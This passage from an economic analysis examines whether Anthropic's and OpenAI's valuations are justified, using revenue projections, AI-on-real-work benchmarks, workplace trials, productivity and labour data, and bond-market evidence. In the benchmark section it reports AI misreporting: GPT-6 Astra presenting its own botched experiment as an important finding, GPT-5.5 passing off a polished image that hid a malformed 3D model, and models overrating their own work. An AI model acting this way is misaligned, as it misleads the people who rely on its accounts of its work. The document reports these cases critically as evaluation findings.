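The required revenue of $519 billion implies a starting value of about $1.63 trillion. The article's footnote gives no starting value, so the calculation may have used a figure from inside the article's range. But the article also warns that $1 trillion of wealth would disappear if revenue came in at half the required amount, which fits only a $2 trillion company. The $519 billion might instead be in today's money, since one of the article's comparisons adjusts for inflation, but inflation would have to average more than 4% a year to explain the difference. A better figure for the required revenue is about $640 billion at a $2 trillion valuation, or about $700 billion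 at $2.2 trillion.

Bernstein and Cummings call their assumptions conservative, and the 30% operating margin does favour Anthropic, because the median for technology companies in the S&P 500 is 23.9%. At the median margin, Anthropic would need about $800 billion of revenue. The ratio of 21.3 times profit may be too harsh, though, because a company still growing very fast in 2031 would have a higher one. At 40 times profit and a 30% margin, Anthropic would need $340 billion of revenue.

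Other investors get lower requirements mainly by assuming the company will be worth more at the end of the forecast. Chan Ahn, who runs the investment firm Tessera PE, estimates that a $2 trillion valuation needs about $725 billion of revenue by 2036, according to Webull. He uses a 10% discount rate and a 25% margin. With the same discount rate and margin, Peterson's formula gives about $1.35 trillion. Most of the difference comes from the terminal value. Ahn values the company in 2036 at 25 times its free cash flow, which at a 10% discount rate implies growth of nearly 6% a year forever. Peterson assumes 2% growth, which implies a multiple of about 13. By Damodaran's rule, growth after the forecast should not exceed the economy's.

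The investment firm Coatue made an even bolder forecast in January, according to slides obtained by the start-up investing newsletter Newcomer. It projected that Anthropic would be worth $1.995 trillion on 2031 revenue of $200 billion and operating profit before depreciation of $48 billion. That is about 41 times the profit. If Coatue meant the company's value in about 2030, someone who bought shares this December at a $2 trillion valuation would earn nothing over four years even if the forecast came true. But Coatue also expected revenue of $18 billion in 2026, and Anthropic took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of the year. The best argument its shareholders have against all these calculations is that forecasts of Anthropic's sales have so far been too low.

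### How fast companies have grown at this size

Anthropic reached $10 billion of yearly revenue in about three and a half years, while ServiceNow took 20 years and Shopify 18, according to the venture investor Tunguz. But from $68 billion, each doubling requires customers to spend tens or hundreds of billions of dollars more. The table compares the growth that the newer valuations require with the growth large companies have achieved from a similar size.

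| Company | Starting revenue | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, from fiscal 2024 | $61bn | 2 years | 88% |
| Amazon, from 2012 | $61bn | 10 years | 24% |
| Alphabet, from 2014 | $66bn | 10 years | 18% |
| Anthropic, needed at $2tn, lenient | $68bn | 10 years | 28% |
| Anthropic, needed at $2tn, strict | $68bn | 10 years | 47% |
| OpenAI, needed at $1.43tn, lenient | $40bn | 10 years | 31% |
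| OpenAI, needed at $1.43tn, strict | $40bn | 10 years | 50% |

Even in the lenient case, Anthropic would have to beat Amazon's pace for a decade. In the strict case, it would have to grow about twice as fast as Amazon did. Nvidia grew faster than any of these rates by selling chips to companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, but only for two years so far. Nvidia is also unusually profitable. It earned $120.1 billion on revenue of $215.9 billion last year, according to Fortune (2026). Tunguz argues that Anthropic could become more valuable than Nvidia once it had $200 billion of revenue, if investors valued it at the same 22 times sales. With a cash margin of 25%, that would be 88 times Anthropic's free cash flow. For Nvidia, 22 times sales was only about 40 times profit.

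Bernstein and Cummings note that their $519 billion is more than 14 times Google's revenue in its fifth year as a public company, after adjusting for inflation. It is also more than twice Meta's current revenue and $80 billion more than Google's. These comparisons are a little unfair to Anthropic, which listed at a far larger size than Google did, but they show how little precedent there is for such a figure.

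Peterson cites a Reuters report that Anthropic forecasts revenue of $190 to $200 billion for 2028, while other accounts put the date at the end of the decade. If Anthropic reaches that revenue in 2028, it would then need to grow about 20% a year for eight years to meet the lenient requirement for a $2 trillion valuation, a slower rate than Amazon managed. The strict requirement would still call for 41% a year, which no company has ever sustained starting from that size.

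capefearadvisors runs the calculation forwards and works out what a buyer at $2 trillion would earn over ten years if Anthropic, after next year, matched Alphabet's best decade. If next year's revenue is near $82 billion, which carries the third quarter's slowdown forward, the buyer earns 2.2% to 4.5% a year. A US government bond pays about 5% with almost no risk. If next year's revenue is about $193 billion, the buyer earns 11.4% to 13.9%. That would be the lowest outcome among the growth rates capefearadvisors measured from the S-1, but it would also mean reaching the company's own reported 2028 target a year early. Six quarters of growth history, as capefearadvisors points out, can't settle which year is coming.

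### The bill for the whole industry

Cloud companies have spent far more on AI than OpenAI and Anthropic have, and their share prices also depend on future sales. Bernstein and Cummings cite independent estimates, compiled by Callum Williams of *The Economist*, that the big spenders would need between $2.4 trillion and $3.0 trillion of extra AI revenue a year by 2030 to justify their investment, five to six times what they now make from AI. Their own earlier estimate was $13 to $18 trillion over ten years. The consulting firm Bain estimates that AI needs $2 trillion of yearly revenue by 2030 to justify its computing and expects a shortfall of $800 billion, according to Fortune (2026).

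The estimates agree fairly well, but they all depend on how long an AI chip stays useful, which nobody knows. If chips last longer than analysts assume, their owners need less revenue each year to pay for them. Cummings expects trillions of dollars of profit from AI eventually, but he objects to how soon current spending requires it.

An investor can compare the industry's requirement with Peterson's, but adding them would count some money twice, because much of what customers pay Anthropic becomes its suppliers' revenue too. OpenAI's reported projection for 2030 and Anthropic's for 2028 add up to about $550 billion, less than a quarter of what the big spenders need. Unless the cloud companies sell much more AI directly to their own customers or the two AI companies outgrow their own forecasts, some of the data centres will not earn back their cost. Investors in the data centres are therefore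 relying on a bolder forecast than investors in Anthropic are, at least for the next four years.

### How much of the economy this would take

At the newer prices, OpenAI and Anthropic together would need year-ten revenue equal to 4.5% of today's world GDP in the strict case and 1.2% in the lenient one. If world GDP grew by 4% a year in nominal terms, those shares would be about 3% and 0.8% by 2036. The companies' value added would be an even smaller share. Anthropic alone would need revenue of $0.8 trillion to $3.1 trillion, or 3% to 10% of the $30 trillion market it reportedly described to investors.

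Revenue of $5.4 trillion would be more than twice what the 191 technology companies in the S&P 1500 sold last year. But investors who pay today's prices aren't necessarily assuming that AI companies will absorb most of the economy, or even a tenth of it, and they don't need the fastest growth that Anthropic describes. Anthropic's economic scenarios put American GDP in 2030 at $34.1 trillion with modest AI progress and $44.4 trillion with extreme progress, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Model Puts U.S. GDP at $44.4 Trillion in Extreme AI Scenario* (2026). A $2 trillion valuation implies $640 billion of revenue in 2031, which is under 2% of the $34.1 trillion even if all the sales are American.

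How much work AI has to take over to earn that revenue depends on its price. The table assumes that all of the two companies' revenue comes from work that people would otherwise have done, and it uses three price levels from earlier examples: an AI agent priced at half the wage, a bookkeeping service priced at a fifth, and the market report that costs $4 instead of $100.

| Price of AI compared with the wage | Wages replaced, lenient ($1.4tn of revenue) | Wages replaced, strict ($5.4tn of revenue) |
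|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2.8 trillion | $10.7 trillion |
| 20% | $7 trillion | $27 trillion |
| 4% | $35 trillion | $134 trillion |

Wages worldwide total about $60 trillion. If AI work sold for half the human wage, OpenAI and Anthropic would need to do between 5% (the lenient case) and 18% (the strict case) of the world's paid work to earn the required revenue. If it sold for 4% of the wage, the lenient case would require more than half of the world's paid work, and the strict case more than twice as much work as the world pays for. Revenue from advertising, drug royalties and work that nobody could afford before would lower these figures. Competition would raise them, because rivals would do some of the work that AI took over. So a buyer at today's prices doesn't need to believe that AI companies will take over most of the economy, but only if AI work keeps selling for well above what it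 costs to run.

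## Do productivity and labour data show AI taking over a large share of work?

If AI work sells for half the human wage, the present revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic corresponds to about 0.4% of the world's paid work, compared with the 5% to 18% that their newer valuations would require by 2036. This estimate is crude because some of the revenue pays for work that nobody did before, and tokens can replace labour that costs much more. Researchers have looked for better evidence in tests on real jobs, experiments inside companies and national statistics. The effect they measure generally gets smaller as they move from a single task towards the whole economy.

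### Grading AI on real jobs

OpenAI's GDPval test covers work from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and film editors. Professionals compare a piece of AI work with one by an experienced person in the same job, without knowing which is which. In the first round, in autumn 2025, the best AI's work matched or beat the human work about 47% of the time (cited in Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*). That December, OpenAI reported about 71% for its GPT-5.2 model.

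Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* covers models released up to November 2026, but it compares them with one another, so a rising score doesn't show how AI compares with a person. It uses Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866 points and Claude Fable 5.2 has 1,830, so judges would prefer Opus 5.5's work to Fable 5.2's about 55% of the time. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 1,856, is level with Opus 5.5 within the margin of error.

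The Remote Labor Index also compares AI with people, but it is much harder. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for paying clients, such as 3D models, animated advertisements, floor plans and web apps. The projects came from 358 freelancers in 23 fields, and the median project took 11.5 hours, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元 (2026), in *AI打工大排行*. Human judges decide whether the AI's version is at least as good as the professional's.

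When the index appeared in October 2025, the best AI passed 2.5% of projects. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 passed 15.8%, or 38 of the 240, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Another rise of the same proportion would bring the rate to about 100%, though the remaining projects are probably harder than the first 38. Some of the gain came from a better set-up, which gave each AI up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI that criticised its drafts. More capable models have come out since July, so the best score is now probably higher than 15.8%.

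The 240 projects were worth a little over $144,000, or about $600 each. The testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project. A client who spent that much on every project and accepted 15.8% of the results would pay about $950 per usable result. Clients could pay much less by giving AI only the projects that suit it, and many attempts cost less than the limit.

Checking the work also takes effort. GPT-5.5 once delivered a polished picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was malformed. A judge had to open the 3D file to notice. When the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges had passed 6.25%. Tests that rely on AI to grade AI may therefore exaggerate how much work the newest models can do.

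Epoch AI also tested leading models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks from five areas, including graphic design and research planning, which Epoch marked against the standards it sets for employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task. In October the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with an answer-length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then reported this as an important finding about the models it was testing.

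Hong (2026) reported in November on a second round of Epoch's test. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. They reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and rated their own output above better human work. Two Claude models did match a paid contractor at analysing a data centre. Epoch had dropped the task of making simple charts because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and Epoch now partly automates its chart-making.

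An AI that is right most of the time can still save little time. Suppose a task takes a person five hours, checking the AI's version takes one, and the person starts again from scratch if it fails. If 16% of the AI's attempts are good enough, the task takes an average of 5.2 hours, which is longer than doing it without AI. The average falls to 3.5 hours at 50% and 1.5 hours at 90%. People can often repair a poor draft, so AI saves more time in practice than this example suggests, but most of the saving still comes late in the AI's improvement. AI could improve for years without much economic effect and then have a large one quite suddenly.

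These tests cover a small part of the economy. The data company Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matches 29 AI tests to the official list of American jobs and finds that they cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, or about 5%. They reach 29 of 36 computing and mathematical occupations but only 12 of 89 in health care. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) think that test makers are wrong to choose fields by their share of GDP, because AI's impact is so uneven, and concentrate instead on areas such as chip design and cybersecurity. That is sensible for tracking the best models, but an investor who wants to know how much of the wage bill AI could take needs tests that include work in care homes and on building sites.

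Machines are much further from taking over physical work, mainly because of cost. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can already do three quarters of physical tasks, though often only in controlled settings, and that robots or language models could do some part of about 80% of all American work. But robots cost less than people for only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. Anthropic has no obvious reason to understate the market for automation, so its estimate is evidence against counting physical work to reach $30 trillion.

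### Trials inside companies

A trial can show whether AI helps people do their actual jobs if it assigns access to AI at random. Otherwise the most eager or able workers may adopt AI first, and the effect of their skill will be mistaken for an effect of AI.

METR ran the best-known trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks on open-source software that they had worked on for years, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but it increased their time by 19%. Afterwards, they still believed that it had made them about 20% faster. This is good reason to distrust surveys in which people estimate their own gains.

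By contrast, in METR's follow-up, reported in February 2026, programmers who had taken part before finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, though both results were too uncertain to rule out no effect. By then many programmers refused to do some of their work without AI, even for pay, and left out the tasks where they expected it to help most. METR therefore thought the real gain was probably larger. As AI improves, it gets harder to find people who will work without it, so this kind of trial may soon become impossible.

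Larger trials have mostly tested older and weaker tools. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues) combined three experiments in which Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company gave a coding assistant to randomly chosen programmers. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied a company that gave its customer support staff an AI that suggested replies. Some teams got it months before others, so those still waiting served as the comparison. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), half of a group of office workers got an assistant inside their email, documents and meetings.

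| Trial | Sample | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| METR, early 2025 | 16 programmers, 246 tasks | Tasks took 19% longer |
| METR, follow-up | 57 programmers, over 800 tasks | 18% faster for returning programmers, 4% for new ones (both uncertain) |
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 programmers | 26% more tasks completed |
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | 5,172 support agents | 15% more problems solved per hour |
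| Dillon and colleagues | About 6,000 office workers | Users spent 3 hours a week less on email, with no clear change in meetings |

The 26% is an estimate, and the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from about 6% to 46%. The office trial helps explain why gains shrink inside an organisation, because workers could answer email faster on their own, but shorter meetings required everyone to change.

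Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that chatbots could affect, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time. Pay and hours had not changed, and the data rule out an average effect above 1%. The study covers the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, so a similar survey today would probably find larger savings. Still, its results suggest that applying a 26% gain in programming to all office workers could overstate AI's effect.

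### What the productivity figures say

Productivity in American business outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since the third quarter of 2020. Output grew while hours worked stayed the same, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). This growth is consistent with AI starting to take over work, but doesn't establish it on its own.

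Productivity growth over the whole year was a much more ordinary 2.4%, so the three quarters before the jump averaged only about 1.6% at an annual rate. Statisticians also revise these figures a lot. They first estimated 3.6% for the quarter, and their first estimate for the year, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was 0.3 points lower than the revised one.

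| American productivity growth, business outside farming | Yearly rate |
|---|---|
| 2007 to 2019 | 1.5% |
| 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| 1947 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| Third quarter of 2026 alone | 4.9% |

Productivity has clearly grown faster since the 2010s, by about 0.8 percentage points a year. AI can explain only part of that, because three of the nearly seven years since 2019 came before ChatGPT. According to *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, thinks the gains so far predate AI. He could be wrong about the latest quarters, because some of the most capable AI agents are only months old.

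The figures that best support the optimists are for companies outside finance, whose productivity rose 5.0% over the year and whose profit per unit of output rose 18.7%. But these companies include chip designers and cloud providers, which are earning large sums from selling chips and computing power for AI. Productivity in manufacturing, where language models matter less, was slightly lower than a year earlier.

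### Building AI and using it

Spending on AI can raise GDP before AI has done any useful work. Suppose a company spends $40 billion on a data centre in the United States, including $25 billion on imported chips. Imports don't count as American production, so the project adds $15 billion to American GDP that year, even if the computers later sit idle.

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, calculated that investment in software and information-processing equipment accounted for 92% of American GDP growth in the first half of 2025. He noted that other industries would have grown faster without that investment, because interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower. His figure also includes imported chips, so it overstates how much the investment added to growth.

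Output produced with AI is harder to see. As in the earlier bookkeeper example, replacing a worker with AI doesn't by itself raise GDP, so AI companies' revenue could multiply for several years with little effect on GDP.

### Labour's share of income

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* reported the lowest share since the series began in 1947, and the share fell again to 52.7% in the third quarter. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) uses a different measure, employees' pay as a share of all income in the economy, which was 49.6% in the third quarter. Company profits took a record share.

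Labour's share of income began falling decades ago, and globalisation and the growth of very profitable large companies are both older explanations than AI. The decline is also consistent with AI moving income from workers to owners. If AI took over a tenth of all paid work, the displaced workers found no other jobs and output stayed the same, labour's share would fall by about five percentage points. In the latest quarter it fell by a tenth of a point, which could easily be noise.

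Real pay per hour rose 0.7% over the year while productivity rose 2.4%. Falling bargaining power would produce such a gap, but it can also arise when consumer prices rise faster than the prices of what businesses sell, even if employers pay workers a steady share of sales.

### Young workers

The most worrying evidence about jobs comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who use monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They rank occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then compare employment in the most and least exposed ones within each age group. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations has fallen behind employment in the least exposed since late 2022, but this has not happened among experienced workers in the same occupations.

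Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement*, puts the gap for young workers at 19%, up from 15% in July 2025. According to Eclibra's *ИИ первым бьёт по входу в профессию* (2026), an article written by an AI agent, employment of young Americans fell 11% in exposed occupations and rose 10% in protected ones. Those two changes alone would produce a 19% gap, nearly half of it from growth in protected occupations, so the gap does not mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs to AI.

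The 2025 version of the paper still found a 16% gap when it compared exposed and unexposed jobs within the same firm. This comparison addresses the objection that software companies hired too many people in 2021 and stopped when interest rates rose, because a general hiring freeze would affect both groups. The gap also remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out technology firms and jobs that people can do from home, and it was concentrated in work that AI can do by itself.

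The 2026 update is more cautious. 冷眸 (2026), in *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”*, lists the researchers' reasons. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it had opened before many firms used AI, and it is larger in ADP's data than in some national surveys. With better data, the comparison within firms also depends more on the exact method. The researchers call the pattern descriptive and do not claim to have proved that AI caused it.

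Even if AI caused the whole shortfall, it would affect only a small share of work. If workers aged 22 to 25 hold 8% of American jobs and two fifths of those jobs are highly exposed to AI, a 19% shortfall in the exposed jobs would equal about 0.6% of all jobs. The shortfall would matter far more as an early sign, because firms that hire fewer beginners now will have fewer experienced staff later, and because cutting recruitment is easier than dismissing people.

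Other researchers who have looked for the same effect disagree about it. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the official household survey to check whether graduates had unusual trouble finding work in the summer of 2026. They compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees, since a weak economy would affect those groups too. Recent graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly relative to either group, even counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. This doesn't contradict the payroll data, since a graduate who can't find work as a programmer may take a job in a shop and never be counted as unemployed.

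Studies outside America make a similar comparison between occupations that are exposed to AI and those that are not. In October 2026 the Banque de France reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total employment. In Germany, according to Eclibra, the ifo institute measured a 14% fall in the employment of people aged 20 to 24 in the most exposed occupations, while total employment in those occupations grew 1.8%. Statistics Canada, the main exception, found that hiring of young Canadians had fallen in every group of occupations, including those with little exposure to AI, and that the decline began before ChatGPT. If the same explanation applied elsewhere, young people's difficulties would come mainly from a weak market for entry-level workers.

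Total employment can also stay stable while larger gains and losses for different groups of workers offset each other. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) uses data from 41 countries to separate two effects of AI adoption on a firm. The firm becomes more productive, sells more and needs more workers of all kinds, but it also gives AI some of the tasks that particular workers used to do. For example, a firm's accountants could lose work while its sales staff gain it.

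Freelance work should show the effects of AI early, because clients can stop buying it at any time. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, which followed 49,610 freelancers on the Upwork marketplace through 2.3 million contracts between 2021 and early 2026. Demand in the categories most exposed to AI fell by about 7%. Qualifications and past ratings also became worse predictors of who got hired, while the hourly rate became a better one, so AI may be lowering the price of skilled work before it removes much of it. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, emphasises that clients have larger budgets and buy more hours for projects involving AI. This finding is compatible with the fall in demand, but OpenAI has an interest in it.

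Few workers say they have lost a job to AI. In a YouGov survey of 1,250 Americans in the summer of 2026, about 3% said so, while 9% said AI had helped them get a promotion, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). American employers normally lay off or dismiss about 1% of their workers every month, so 3% in more than three years is a small addition. However, workers don't always know why they lost a job, and the survey doesn't capture jobs that employers never advertised.

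The national job figures for November 2026 were unremarkable. Unemployment fell to 4.03%, its lowest since January 2025, and 80.7% of people of prime working age had a job. The number of jobs fell by 6,000, but Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, calls a fall that small ordinary monthly noise.

### Why the statistics might lag

Economists who expect large effects have a good explanation for these small ones. In 2021 Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson described a "productivity J-curve", in which a major new technology seems to lower productivity at first and later raises it. Firms have to redesign their work, train people and organise their data, and statisticians count the cost of this but not most of what it creates.

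Measured productivity growth can be too low while firms reorganise around AI and too high afterwards. Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce $10 million a year, and it moves ten of them to redesigning its work around AI. Output falls to $9 million with the same hours, so measured productivity drops by 10%, although the ten people are building something valuable. Two years later they return to their old jobs, and the firm produces $11.5 million. Measured productivity jumps by 28%, which overstates the improvement because part of it is a return on the redesign work, which was never counted as output. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors estimated that correcting for this effect in earlier software investment put American productivity 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017.

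Statistics also miss benefits that people get for free. Avinash Collis and Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much money they would want for giving up generative AI for a month, and estimated from the answers that it was worth $97 billion to them in 2024, or about 0.3% of GDP. This benefit doesn't support a valuation, because it is value that users did not pay for.

Forecasters can use the J-curve to explain away any disappointing productivity figure, so they need to say when they expect the gains. Computers took a long time to affect productivity. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that they were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the gains came only in the late 1990s. If investors in AI companies had to wait that long, discounting would remove most of the value.

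To justify their prices on strict assumptions, OpenAI and Anthropic need joint revenue of about $5.4 trillion in 2036, which would mean growing about 48% a year from today. The table assumes that AI sells for half the wage of the workers it replaces, that total wages stay at $60 trillion and that displaced workers find equally productive jobs.

| Year | Joint revenue | Share of the world's paid work | Extra productivity growth a year since the previous row |
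|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.1 trillion | 0.4% | |
| 2031 | $0.8 trillion | 2.5% | 0.4 points |
| 2034 | $2.5 trillion | 8% | 2 points |
| 2036 | $5.4 trillion | 18% | Nearly 6 points |

On this path, the effect would be hard to see in the official figures before 2031, because an effect of 0.4 points is little more than the 0.3 points by which statisticians recently revised a single year's growth. Weak productivity data in 2028 would be no reason to sell. But from about 2032 productivity growth should exceed 4% a year, well above the roughly 3% of the internet boom, and if it doesn't, the strict case will have failed. The lenient case needs only about half a point a year on average over the decade, and the national data may never be enough to confirm or refute it.

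Forecasts of a faster takeover can be checked sooner. In Anthropic's scenario of extreme progress, American GDP reaches $44.4 trillion in 2030, which would require growth of about 8% a year from now. If growth is still near its usual rate at the end of 2028, that scenario will be practically impossible.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), Nordhaus tested whether economic data showed signs of approaching explosive growth. In his model, machines easily replace other inputs and keep getting cheaper. As a result, productivity growth speeds up year after year, capital takes a rising share of income, the stock of capital grows faster than output, and computers and software become a larger part of that stock. Most of his tests for these signs came out negative, and he concluded that such a takeoff was not near.

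His data ended before ChatGPT, so the tests are worth repeating. But the two that concern the stock of capital are poor guides at the moment, because a boom in building data centres would raise both measures even if the data centres turned out to be useless. The figures below are easier to interpret. The middle column assumes that AI takes over half of today's paid work within ten years, which halves the hours needed for today's output.

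| Indicator | If AI took over half of paid work in ten years | Latest American figure |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | Grows about 7 points a year faster than it otherwise would | Up 2.4% over the year |
| Hours worked | Fall about 7% a year, unless people find other work | Up 0.2% over the year |
| Labour's share of output | Falls towards 26%, unless people find other work | 52.7% |
| Real pay per hour | Grows faster in Nordhaus's model, collapses in Korinek and Suh's full automation | Up 0.7% over the year |
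| Unemployment | Far above its usual range, unless people find other work | 4.03% |
| Prime-age people with a job | Falls steadily, with the same exception | 80.7% |

Only labour's share of income is outside its historical range, and it is still twice as high as it would be after such a takeover. Pay is weak evidence because the models disagree about whether a takeover would raise or lower it. Output per hour is a better measure because it should rise whether or not displaced workers find new jobs, though it would rise less if they moved into low-productivity work. A takeover would require it to grow about four times as fast as it does now.

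## What do interest rates, share prices and investment say about these forecasts?

Productivity and employment figures measure what has already happened. Bond prices, share prices and data centre budgets depend on what people expect, so economists can use them to infer those expectations. Someone who lends money for 30 years at a fixed rate, for instance, probably doesn't expect to find a much better use for it in that time. The inference is never exact, because different expectations can lead to the same price.

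### Why fast growth should raise interest rates

In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from low long-term interest rates that either AI would take decades to transform the world or investors were badly underestimating it. That autumn, they set out the theory in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*.

Their argument starts with saving. Most people would rather spread their spending over their lives than be poor one year and rich the next. Someone who expects to be ten times richer in ten years has little reason to save now and a good reason to borrow. If most people expected this, there would be many borrowers and few lenders, and interest rates would rise until enough people agreed to lend. People who expected AI to kill everyone wouldn't save either, so that fear would also push rates up. The simplest formula is

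r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real (after-inflation) interest rate, and g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. ρ is impatience, the return people want for waiting even if they won't get any richer. Any yearly chance of extinction adds to ρ. σ measures how readily people move spending from one year to another, and is unrelated to the σ for tasks in the earlier formulas. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 1% gives an interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

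The best measure of the real rate is the yield on bonds whose payments rise with inflation. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, put this yield at 2.7% for 30-year US bonds in May 2026. At the same impatience and σ, that corresponds to growth of 1.7% a year, an ordinary rate.

But a low yield doesn't show that investors have ruled out explosive growth. Suppose they expect 1% growth for 20 years, followed by ten years of either 1% or 30%. A bond that pays $1 in 30 years is worth 55 cents today if growth stays at 1%, and less than 5 cents if it jumps to 30%, because an extra dollar would matter far less to people that rich. The bond's price is the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, so a small chance of explosive growth lowers it only slightly.

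| Chance of 30% growth in years 21 to 30 | Real yield on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.3% |
| 20% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 4.1% |
| Certain | 10.9% |

The actual yield therefore fits steady growth of 1.7% and a one-in-five chance of explosive growth equally well. Assuming an earlier explosion would hardly change the middle rows, because the bond is already almost worthless if growth explodes. So the yield is good evidence that investors as a group don't think explosive growth is nearly certain, but weak evidence about whether they give it a 5% or a 20% chance. An investor who is sure that the others are wrong could sell long-term bonds short, and would profit as soon as the others changed their minds.

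Chow and colleagues also found that in past data from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real yields tended to be followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. But growth in those countries never came close to 30%, so the data can't confirm that the formula works for growth that fast.

Share prices are a worse guide than bonds, because faster growth raises both companies' profits and the rate at which investors discount them. The terminal value formula values a stake in every company at next year's cash flow divided by r − g. If σ is 1 and impatience is 1%, r − g is always 1%, so the stake is worth 100 times that cash flow however fast the economy grows. If σ is 0.5, raising growth from 2% to 5% halves the price, from 33 times cash flow to 17.

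### Why rates could stay low anyway

Uncertainty lowers interest rates, because people save more when they're afraid of becoming poor. With σ at 1, the full formula subtracts half the variance of growth. This lowers the rate by only 0.02 percentage points if growth typically strays two points from its average, but by two points if it strays 20. Rates might also stay low if AI keeps creating products that people want to save for, or if people care mainly about being richer than their neighbours.

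The gains from growth can also go mostly to other people. In a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The extra return investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. If he is right, AI could make the economy grow five times as fast and still make most future profits worth less today. At a discount rate of 20%, $100 in ten years is worth $16 today, compared with $25 at Peterson's strict rate.

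Bond yields respond to news about AI, but in the opposite direction from what the simple formula predicts. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studied American government bonds around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields rarely fell that much around randomly chosen dates.

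They then divided the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. Forecasters moved their date for general AI closer around the time of 17 releases and further away around the time of the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17. The result held when the researchers removed any one release, but weakened when they removed certain pairs or trios.

Under the standard theory, each release would have lowered investors' forecasts of yearly growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or their forecasts of the yearly chance of an extreme event such as extinction by about 0.1 points. If nothing had reversed the effect between releases, 30 releases would have taken 1.5 points off expected growth, which is hard to believe. Andrews and Farboodi discuss three other explanations. The people who buy safe bonds may expect AI to make them poorer, as in Maresca's model. The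 rich may gain most from AI and save much of the gain. Or faster growth may make American government debt look safer.

The last effect could be sizeable. Wachter and Wachter calculate that two extra percentage points of yearly growth would cut America's debt from about 120% of GDP to about 65% over 30 years, compared with no AI boom. They think this could offset 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of any rise in interest rates. Since the evidence can't separate these explanations, a fall in yields shows that investors take AI seriously but not whether they expect it to speed up growth.

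### What the data centre budgets imply

Companies' spending also reflects their expectations. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle account for most spending on AI infrastructure. Wachter and Wachter compiled these five companies' capital expenditure, mainly from company filings and forecasts.

| Year | Capital expenditure of the five firms ($bn) | Compared with US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 155 | 0.6% |
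| 2024 | 226 | 0.8% |
| 2025 | 381 | 1.2% |
| 2026, forecast | 755 | 2.4% |
| 2027, estimate | 1,090 | 3.4% |

Investment in telecommunications peaked at about 1.5% of GDP during the late-1990s boom. The comparison with the five firms is rough, because their totals include warehouses and spending abroad.
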